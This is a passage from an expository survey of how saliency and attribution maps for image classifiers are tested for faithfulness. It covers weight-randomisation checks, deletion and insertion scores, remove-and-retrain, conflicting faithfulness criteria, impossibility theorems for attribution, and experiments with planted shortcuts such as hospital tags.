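Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image without using a network or training data. Its output looked strikingly like some of the attribution maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Edges outline objects, and most viewers expect a classifier to use objects, so they can easily mistake a picture of the edges for an explanation of the prediction.

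### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why this happens. They began with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. Let $y$ be a small patch of the image, $w_i$ the filters, and $v_i$ the weight that connects filter $i$'s response at this patch to the class score. Guided Backpropagation draws the patch as a multiple of

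$$\sum_{i:\; w_i\cdot y > 0} \max(v_i, 0)\, w_i$$

The sum includes only filters that responded to the patch, because ReLU sets the outputs of the others to zero. It also includes only positive $v_i$, because the method discards negative signals during the backward pass. The map is therefore a sum of filters that respond to the patch, which resemble it on average even if they are untrained.

Suppose a patch has two pixels and there are four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The patch (1, 0) excites the first two. If both have $v_i = 1$, their sum is (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness. Likewise, the patch (0, 1) excites the first and third filters, whose sum is (0, 2). An ordinary gradient map also includes negative $v_i$. If the two filters excited by (1, 0) have $v_i$ of 1 and −1, the map is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch.

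With many filters, the chance differences average out. Nie and colleagues proved that Guided Backpropagation then approximately reproduces the whole input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain, while the plain gradient gives random noise. Filters in real networks are small, and fewer filters are needed to reproduce a small patch. For filters that cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about 1,000 are enough to keep the error below 0.1. The argument extends to deeper networks with random weights.

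Training removes some of the background from the map, because trained filters no longer point in all directions and patches that excite none of them disappear. Adebayo and colleagues explain why edges stand out. They analysed a network with a single filter and found that the gradient at a pixel depends only on where the filter is active nearby. This pattern of activity is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge.

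The theory also explains why workers in the study by Selvaraju and colleagues could not tell which of two objects a Guided Backpropagation map was meant to explain. Nie and colleagues made such maps of a tabby cat with a trained VGG-16, and the maps hardly changed when they used a randomly chosen class instead of the predicted one.

### Tasks on which Guided Backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but argue that the tests had used unsuitable images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a network with random weights may well respond to the digit, as a trained network does. Even a perfect method could then produce similar maps for both networks. Photographs in ImageNet often have a single object in the centre, which may cause the same problem.

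They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from what an untrained network would produce. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST image, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, each to 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from the random network's. In another task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph that came from a particular group of five classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network had random weights, but only the espresso after training.

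These examples disprove the claim that Guided Backpropagation always ignores the weights. They are less useful for estimating how often it does so, because Yona and Greenfeld present example maps without similarity scores. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reasonably concludes that a failure applies to a combination of method, network and task, not to the method in general.

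Suppose that the maps from the trained and the random network both highlight the digit, and that both are correct. The method is then not at fault, but its map is still not evidence that the network has learned anything, because an untrained network would have produced it too. Yona and Greenfeld defend the method against an unfair judgment, but their argument does not make maps of single-object photographs more informative for someone deciding whether to trust a classifier.

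The result of the weight test also depends on the network's design. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the test on three object detectors, networks that recognise objects and draw a box around each one. On EfficientDet-D0, Guided Backpropagation passed because its map became noisy once the weights were random. This detector has no ReLUs, so the method discards no negative signals and becomes the ordinary gradient, as the theory of Nie and colleagues would predict. On Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern. SSIM stayed high because the pattern was similar before and after randomisation, although its centre had moved.

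Padmanabhan and colleagues used only 15 images and set no fixed threshold for passing. They write in one place that all the methods pass because every map changed to some extent, and in another that Faster R-CNN fails. Anyone who reports a pass should say how much change was required.

### Noise and unchanged lower layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that the weight test disagrees with tests that blur the highlighted regions and record how far the class's probability falls. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat gradient maps and integrated gradients on the blurring tests but did worse on the weight test. Several of these researchers had invented LRP and so had an interest in the outcome, but their main arguments are proofs that anyone can check.

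Noise lowers SSIM. If two maps are statistically unrelated, their covariance is zero and their SSIM is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and output new random numbers each time would therefore do about as well as possible on the randomization test. The same is true if the test uses rank correlation. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so some of the credit given to gradient maps in this test may be undeserved.

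If two maps have the same mean and variance, and the constants in SSIM are negligible, their SSIM equals their correlation. Suppose a method always draws the same outline of the photograph, with a variance of 1, and adds noise with a variance of 3 that differs from network to network. Maps from two networks share only the outline, so their SSIM is 1/(1+3), or 0.25. Without the noise it would be 1. The noisy method therefore seems to depend on the weights far more than the noiseless one, although neither method's maps contain anything the networks have learned.

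Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the output down. The lower layers keep their trained weights until the last stages. If these layers don't respond to a patch of smooth lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, whatever its weights. A faithful map must therefore leave the lake blank before and after randomisation, which raises the similarity score. When they randomised everything above layer 12 in VGG-16, LRP's maps still showed the outlines of a fish and a golf ball and left out grass and water.

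The strongest responses in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Suppose a layer with random weights receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every input in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. The regions that strongly activated the trained lower layers will therefore usually dominate the map, even when the layers above have random weights.

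Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals. Because the network was still doing much the same thing, a faithful map should have changed little, as LRP's map did.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a method that explains the distance between two images' representations, using pictures of a bee and a fly. It randomised four layers of the network from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time, and compared each resulting map with the original. Eleven of the twelve correlations lay between −0.18 and 0.30, but randomising the fourth layer alone gave 0.92. The high correlation could be due to a fault in the method, or the network may hardly have needed that layer. To tell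 which, one would have to check how much randomising the layer changed the network's output.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the weight test. Their first revision randomizes layers starting from the input side, so that no trained layers remain beneath random ones. It also reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before making the comparison. As Binder and colleagues would expect, gradient-based methods scored worse after the averaging, while Guided Backpropagation's scores barely changed.

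However, the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Binder and colleagues were right that noise distorts the comparison, but the noise that averaging can remove explains only about a tenth of the gap between methods on these networks.

The other revision doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's attribution values into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the fraction of pixels in bin $i$. The score is the relative rise in entropy from the original map $e$ to the map $\hat{e}$ of a fully random network:

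$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

If the original map's values fall equally into two bins and the new map's equally into four, the entropy doubles and the score is 1. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. This score avoids SSIM's sensitivity to noise, but a histogram ignores where the pixels are, so a map whose bright spot moved from the cat to the sofa could score zero.

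The choice of test changes which methods rank highest. With the entropy score, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image. This reverses the 2018 result. No method was always best, and in some settings random numbers ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP, though by small margins.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give stable results after slight disturbances to the image or network and different results after severe ones. They compared the three tests in 16 combinations of dataset, network and attribution methods, and the original was never the best. However, the original scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74, so the improvement is modest and often within the margin of error.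 None of the three tests is reliable enough to rank attribution methods with similar scores.

Every method tested changed at least somewhat when the weights were randomised, so by that minimal standard all of them pass, including Guided Backpropagation. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Passing is then at most a necessary condition for a faithful map, since a map of random numbers would also pass. A failure counts against a method only if the randomisation changed what the network responds to and the images would have revealed the change. A reported result means little without the similarity measure, the treatment of signs, the order of randomisation and the kind of images.

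### What a pass supports in a 2025 paper

Researchers who propose a new kind of map now often include the weight test. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) designed a classifier that cuts a photograph into patches and computes each class score as a sum of contributions from the patches. Its attribution map shows these contributions. To check the map, they randomised the network from the output down, as in 2018, and computed two kinds of correlation between the original map and each new one, ignoring sign. Both correlations were below 0.5 once the classification layer was random, and they levelled off as more layers were randomised. The researchers conclude that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

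The test supports only the conclusion that the map depends on the weights and is therefore more than an edge detector. It can't establish that the map highlights the right regions, because a map of random numbers would have had an even lower correlation. Even with a correlation below 0.5, part of the map may come from the photograph or the network's design, since unrelated maps correlate at about zero.

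The network's design gives Jeanneret and colleagues better evidence. The network computes its score by adding up the contributions that the map shows, whereas most attribution methods divide up a score that the network computed in some other way. But each patch's weight in the sum depends on the other patches, so a patch may be bright partly because of something elsewhere in the photograph.

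## Pixel deletion tests and the limits proved for attribution

Randomisation tests can't show whether a map marks the right regions. To check that, researchers alter the marked regions and record how the network's output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did by hand with the source tag. Automatic versions score maps for thousands of photographs at a time.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the deletion and insertion tests in 2018, and both remain in wide use. In the deletion test, a program ranks the pixels of a photograph by their attribution and replaces them, highest first, with the matching pixels of a reference image. The reference is usually black, a uniform grey or a blurred copy of the photograph. After each step the program records the probability of the class. In the insertion test it starts from the reference image and restores the photograph's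 pixels in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two scores as averages over all $N$ steps:

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(I_{\mathrm{del}}^{(k)}\big)_t, \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(I_{\mathrm{ins}}^{(k)}\big)_t$$

Here $I_{\mathrm{del}}^{(k)}$ is the photograph without its top $k$ pixels, $I_{\mathrm{ins}}^{(k)}$ is the reference image with those $k$ pixels restored, and $f(\cdot)_t$ is the probability of the class $t$ that the map explains. Each average is the area under a curve. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

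Suppose a photograph of a dog has four regions (head, body, grass and sky), and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90. One attribution map ranks the regions in that order, and another ranks them in reverse.

| Regions deleted | Head first | Sky first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Deletion score | 0.175 | 0.525 |

The insertion scores need hardly any new measurements. Restoring the head alone gives the same image as deleting the sky, the grass and the body, so the probability is 0.50. Restoring the body, then the grass, then the sky raises the probability to 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90, and the head-first map's insertion score is 0.75. The sky-first map scores 0.40. *READ* (2026), which tests attribution on video models, leaves out deletion starting with the least relevant region because it produces the same images as insertion.

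Both scores depend only on how a map ranks the regions. A map that gives the head 97% of the credit can score the same as one that gives it 26%, although the two look very different. A good score is evidence for the ranking, but not for the brightness that a viewer sees.

A deletion score also means little without a comparison, since a network's confidence may fall quickly whichever pixels are deleted. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, included a random ranking as a comparison. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise the 38 hand signs of the Bangla manual alphabet, then scored Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps on 200 test photographs with a blurred reference. They also multiplied each photograph by its map, which darkened the unmarked areas, and measured how far the network's confidence dropped.

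| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop in confidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | not measured |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |

The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand and a little beyond it. The tighter maps were less faithful on every measure, even though fingers distinguish the signs. Ahmed and Syfullah explain that the network combines evidence from the whole hand, which a map of a few fingers leaves out. The average drop exaggerates the difference, because a compact map darkens more of the photograph whichever part it marks. Grad-CAM also scored better on deletion and insertion, which avoid this flaw by comparing equal numbers of pixels. In the tests that accompanied Grad-CAM++ in 2017, Grad-CAM++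 mostly scored better, so a developer can't assume that either method will be more faithful for a new network.

Ahmed and Syfullah's results support the claim that Grad-CAM ranks pixels much better than chance, which is weaker than their conclusion that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on. If the hand is usually near the middle of the photograph, a map that highlights the middle of every photograph might also do well. *READ* includes a fixed centre map among its controls, which makes its test harder to pass.

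These scores are also averages over many images. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that such averages assess a method, but someone acting on a single prediction needs to know whether the map for that prediction is faithful.

### Unfamiliar images and retraining

The main objection to deletion tests is that they feed the network images unlike any in its training data. Blacking out a dog's head in a photograph removes the head but also adds a hard-edged black shape, and either change could lower the network's probability for "dog". A map could then score well by marking the pixels whose removal most disrupts its classification.

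One response is to use a less disruptive replacement for the deleted pixels, such as a blur, but the choice of replacement affects the results. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) scored several attribution methods with nine different replacements. On both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, the deletion test's rankings of the methods changed so much with the replacement that the paper calls the test unreliable. The insertion test's rankings varied less on the ResNet-50, but only slightly less on the transformer.

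Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed another response, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images with similar deletions, a drop in accuracy should mean that the deletions removed information.

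They checked this on artificial data whose informative features they knew, using a deliberately bad ranking that put those features last. When they didn't retrain the model, accuracy fell as soon as they removed useless features, which made the bad ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every method at every level of deletion. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three repeats, which takes 120 training runs, so it used the small photographs of CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. Integrated gradients did poorly in that comparison despite its completeness. In a similar experiment, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying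 Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation chose which pixels to delete, networks lost no accuracy until 70% of them were gone.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt such rankings. Its own method scored slightly below Grad-CAM, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed the method's maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias linked to how blurry the maps are, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a later test that avoids retraining. Part of the cause may be that neighbouring pixels are alike, so a retrained network can fill in scattered missing pixels from those around them but can't recover a whole missing patch. The network can also learn from the shape of a hole, since a hole with the exact outline of a horse still indicates a horse. Both effects would favour blobs over fine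 detail, regardless of which is more faithful.

ROAR has a more basic limitation as a way to judge trust. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that it measures a series of retrained networks, so it reveals more about the features in the dataset than about the network someone wants to explain. For the horse classifier that relied on a source tag, a faithful map marks the tag. If researchers delete the tag from every photograph and retrain, the new classifier can learn to recognise horses by their bodies, and accuracy may hardly change. ROAR would then give the map a poor score even though it correctly identified what the original classifier used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that accuracy might not fall until every feature in a redundant set has been removed.

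Artificial data avoid some of these difficulties because the researchers decide what the label depends on. If a planted shape is the only thing that predicts the label and the network is accurate on new images, the network must be using the shape, and a faithful map should mark it. This inference fails if two features predict the label, since the network may use either. The grid pointing game, a partly artificial test, places photographs of different classes side by side and measures how much of the attribution for a class falls on the right photograph. *DAVE* (2026) uses it to evaluate maps of vision transformers. The test can detect a map that marks the wrong photograph, but it can't distinguish a map that marks the horse from one that marks the tag in the right photograph.

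### Current practice on vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches, commonly in a 14-by-14 grid, and at each layer updates each patch's numbers using those of the other patches. Many attribution methods for these networks produce one value per patch, and researchers still mostly judge them by deletion and insertion tests.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) is typical. It blacks out the 196 patches one at a time, first from the most important down and then from the least important up, and subtracts the area under the first curve from the area under the second. On ImageNet its own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382, against 0.369 for the best competitor. The competitor was slightly better when the most important patches were removed first (0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better), so BiCAM's lead came entirely from identifying patches that don't matter. *DAVE*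 removes pixels only from the least important up, so its deletion test can't show whether the top of the ranking is right.

Comparisons between networks need more care than comparisons between maps of one network. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that a small transformer's maps had less than half the deletion score of the maps from two families of convolutional networks. The transformer's maps may be more faithful, or its confidence may collapse sooner whichever pixels are deleted. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) handles this better by subtracting the score of a random map on the same image. It studied transformers with 70% or 90% of their weights removed. Retraining these networks by distillation improved their insertion scores, measured as a gain over random maps. However, the same networks did worse than the original when the insertion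 score was divided by the network's confidence in the intact photograph.

Schinagl and colleagues trained a second network to produce maps that score well on deletion and insertion. Their method, AHA, can also refine the map for a single photograph in a few extra steps. The table shows some of their results for 50,000 ImageNet photographs, averaged over black, grey and blurred references.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Seconds per map |
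|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.29 | 0.50 | 84% | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.55 | 23% | 0.25 |
| ViT-CX | 0.18 | 0.57 | 13% | 0.86 |
| MDA | 0.16 | 0.61 | 49% | 13.6 |
| TIS | 0.14 | 0.64 | 11% | 1.17 |
| AHA | 0.14 | 0.61 | 16% | 0.02 |
| AHA with three extra steps | 0.12 | 0.65 | 12% | 0.55 |

Grad-CAM was the most faithful method on the sign-language network but came last here. MDA beat ViT-CX on deletion and insertion, but its average drop was almost four times as large, so a developer's choice between them would depend on the metric.

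AHA's good scores mainly confirm that its training worked, because a test is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness once researchers have optimised a method for it. Schinagl and colleagues recognise this and describe deletion and insertion as proxies with known shortcomings. They also report further tests, including ROAD and a comparison with object outlines, on which AHA also did well. During training they ranked whole regions of the photograph instead of single pixels, because otherwise the second network could have learned to exploit the classifier's weaknesses with fine patterns. This is a practical case of the objection about unfamiliar images, since a map of such patterns would get an excellent score for finding the pixels that break the classifier.

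Other researchers search for a high-scoring ranking directly. A simple search adds one region at a time and tries every remaining candidate at each step, which takes 1,275 trials for 50 regions. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards unpromising candidates early, so the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of regions rather than its square. They report nearly the same faithfulness as the simple search on CLIP, a large model trained on images and text. Because the search selects regions that restore the output when present and lower it when absent, it has the same built-in advantage on these tests as AHA.

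All these tests evaluate explanations of why the network answered "husky". In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe that a user may instead want to know why it answered "husky" and not "shih-tzu", or why it recognised a dog at all, and that existing scores do not cover these questions. Regions common to images of both breeds, such as a collar, could matter for "dog" but not for the choice of breed.

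### Criteria that rank the same maps in opposite order

Researchers have several other definitions of faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that accepted criteria can contradict each other about the same two explanations. Their example uses three criteria. Let $s(x)$ be the network's score for its predicted class, and let $R$ be the set of features that an explanation marks as important.

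Sufficiency is $s(x) - s(x^{R})$, where $x^{R}$ keeps only the marked features. A low value is good, because it means the marked features nearly support the prediction by themselves. Comprehensiveness is $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$, where $x^{\setminus R}$ has lost the marked features. A high value is good, because it means the prediction needed them. Infidelity uses the attribution values $\phi$ themselves. It changes the input by a random amount $I$ and compares the change in score that the attributions predict with the change that occurs:

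$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

Low infidelity is good.

The example has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only features 2 and 3 present, the score is 7. It is 6 with only features 3 and 4, 5 with only features 1 and 4, and 1 with only features 1 and 2. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each explanation marks its two highest-valued features. For infidelity, the random change removes one feature at a time.

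| Attributions of features 1 to 4 | Marked pair | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Every criterion has a different winner, as the last two rows show most simply. Sufficiency favours the pair 2 and 3, because keeping it leaves a score of 7 rather than 6. Comprehensiveness favours the pair 3 and 4, because removing it leaves a score of 1 rather than 5. The disagreement comes from the criteria, not from an odd model or a measurement error. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, and each number is exactly what its criterion defines. Tomsett and colleagues had already found in experiments that the common scores for attribution maps don't measure the same thing.

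Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model, but a heatmap doesn't specify which statement about the model should be checked. A viewer can take it to show how the score will change, what the prediction depends on, or what would be enough to produce the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use should determine which reading to test. In the horse study, cutting out the tag tested whether the prediction depended on it, and pasting the tag into the car photograph tested whether it could produce the prediction there.

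Their own case study concerns the letters in which American lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit. One proposed procedure divides the risk score among the factors and names those with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure gives each of the first two factors a share of 2, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. The letter may therefore report the largest shares accurately but omit the changes that would help the applicant most.

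### A theorem on complete and linear attributions

Experiments like these can't rule out a better attribution method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit for a whole family of methods. The theorem concerns local questions about a model, such as whether its output would rise if one feature rose slightly. A loan applicant might ask this about her income, and an auditor might ask something similar about whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

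The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature receives the attribution that its own function would receive alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over all orders in which the features could change from baseline to actual values.

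The proof also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image does when the question is about small changes to a photograph. It further assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks satisfy this second assumption.

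Suppose a user looks only at the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature near the input. Let $p$ be her probability of answering correctly for the rising model that is hardest for her, and $q$ the same for the hardest falling model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for every way of reading the attribution,

$$p + q \le 1$$

Tossing a coin scores one half on each measure and reaches the same bound. Always answering "rises" scores 1 on one measure and 0 on the other. The result holds for any two local behaviours, including "sensitive to this feature" and "not sensitive".

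A pair of one-input models shows why. Let $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 4x - 3x^2$, with baseline 0 and input 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so by completeness the only feature must receive an attribution of 1 in both. Integrated gradients agrees, since the average slope of $g$ along the path is

$$\int_0^1 (4 - 6t)\,dt = 4 - 3 = 1$$

But the slope of $f$ at the input is +1, while the slope of $g$ there is $4 - 6 = -2$, because the output of $g$ rises to 4/3 at $x = 2/3$ and then falls. If the input increases from 1 to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ falls to 0.77. An attribution of 1 doesn't show which of these will happen. The proof builds such pairs for any behaviours we might want to distinguish, by adjusting the models' outputs at points away from the input until their attributions match.

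Someone could use the same construction to manipulate an attribution map. The model $h(x) = 0.5 + |x - 0.5|$ is identical to $f$ near the input, but its output at the baseline is 1, so its attribution is 0 and the feature looks irrelevant. In an image classifier, the manipulator could change the outputs for black and dimmed photographs, which users seldom submit, while leaving the outputs for ordinary photographs unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any attribution value for a feature is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the input. A company may not even need to alter its network. Shanklin and colleagues cite Bordt and colleagues (2022) on explanations between parties with opposed interests, where a provider can exploit the ambiguity by selecting an explanation that is difficult to contest.

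### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns the hardest models in a large class, and networks trained on real data may be easier cases. Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence against relying on this. They analysed the simple family $ax^n - x$ at the input 1, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the true slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

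They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of small images. For 20 examples per dataset, they used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They checked these predictions by changing the feature and running the network. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

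The image experiments are limited evidence against heatmaps because they treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels per image, whereas people who look at a heatmap ask about regions. Changing one pixel of a photograph usually affects the output very little, so the right answers may depend on tiny differences. The theorem also extends to groups of features, so regions are not exempt in general. But the experiments don't show how often heatmaps of real networks would mislead someone who asked about a region such as a tag or a ruler.

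The theorem doesn't apply to several practical uses. One is explaining linear models, whose behaviour every tested method recovers exactly. Another is predicting the effect of very small changes to the input, which the plain gradient does correctly for any model that has one. In the example, the two models have gradients of +1 and −2 at the input, which is enough to tell them apart. The guarantee holds only for small enough changes, and the gradient doesn't show how small they must be. The theorem also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM isn't complete, but that isn't evidence in its favour.

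The most useful escape is to query the model itself. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output responds to a feature anywhere within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. She assumes that the output can't change by more than $L$ per unit of the feature. If it deviates by $\varepsilon$ somewhere, it must then also deviate nearby, over a stretch about $2\varepsilon/L$ wide. If she tries $n$ random values, she will detect this with probability

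$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and she will never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and for ten pixels of a watermark Bilodeau and colleagues calculate roughly 20,000 queries. An auditor who already suspects the watermark can avoid most of this cost by removing it or pasting it elsewhere, as in the horse and COVID-19 studies. The theorem doesn't restrict such edits, since they provide information beyond the attribution. It also leaves room for using a heatmap to choose which region to edit, although it gives no guarantee that the heatmap will point to the right one.

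### Rankings of correlated features

Another limit appears when two features carry nearly the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, and what happens when someone retrains the model with a different random seed. They proved that with strongly correlated features no ranking can have all three of these properties:

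- It is faithful, so it reflects the importance of the features in the model at hand.
- It is stable, so it stays the same after retraining.
- It is complete, which here means that it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up.)

The proof is only a few lines long, and the researchers also checked it by computer. Suppose a tag and a coloured border always appear together on photographs of horses. Two training runs may produce equally accurate networks, one relying mostly on the tag and the other mostly on the border. A faithful ranking must put the tag first for one network and the border first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it doesn't rank the tag and the border against each other.

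Caraker and colleagues report that such reversals are common in practice. They used SHAP to rank the features of gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard model for tabular data, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example of a credit model, income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and each can rank first in about half of 20 training runs. A lender could therefore give an applicant a different reason for refusal because the random seed had changed.

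Their remedy is to train many models, average the attributions and report a tie when the difference is too small to trust. They found that fewer than 1% of comparisons reversed with at least 25 models. The average describes what models tend to learn from the data, and it may be wrong about any one of them.

An auditor of a single finished network can therefore ignore this theorem. If the network relies on the tag, that is true of it even if another training run would produce a network that relies on the border. The theorem does matter to developers who fix a fault and retrain. If they remove the tag because a map revealed it, the new network may use the border instead, so they have to test it again. The theorem also matters to researchers who publish a map from one network as evidence of what networks learn from a dataset, since a second training run might have given them the opposite map.

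## Searching for a shortcut that nobody has named

Cutting a source tag out of a horse photograph shows whether a classifier relies on the tag, but someone has to suspect the tag first. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can prompt that suspicion. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

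### Planting a tag, a stripe or a blur

The researchers used X-rays of children's hands in five age groups, knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. They altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background. For instance, only the pre-puberty class in the hand X-rays had the tag, so a network could recognise that class from the tag alone.

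To confirm that a network had adopted the shortcut, they took images that the network $f$ had not assigned to the altered class $j$, added the signal $c$, and counted how many moved into that class:

$$\text{score}(c,j) = P\big(f(x+c) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If the tag moves 900 of 1,000 such X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. They treated a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. The results therefore concern networks that rely almost completely on a shortcut. A weaker dependence, like the one on padding in the aeroplane photographs, is presumably harder to find.

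### Known signal, cause for concern and false alarm

An engineer might notice the problem because the map of a tagged X-ray marks the tag, or because the map of an untagged X-ray looks odd. She might also be misled by a map that marks the tag although the network ignores it. Adebayo and colleagues devised a measure for each possibility, using SSIM to compare maps:

- The known-signal measure compares the faulty network's map of a tagged image with the true explanation, an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
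- The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty and normal networks' maps of the same untagged image. If it is high, the faulty network's map looks normal and will not alert anyone.
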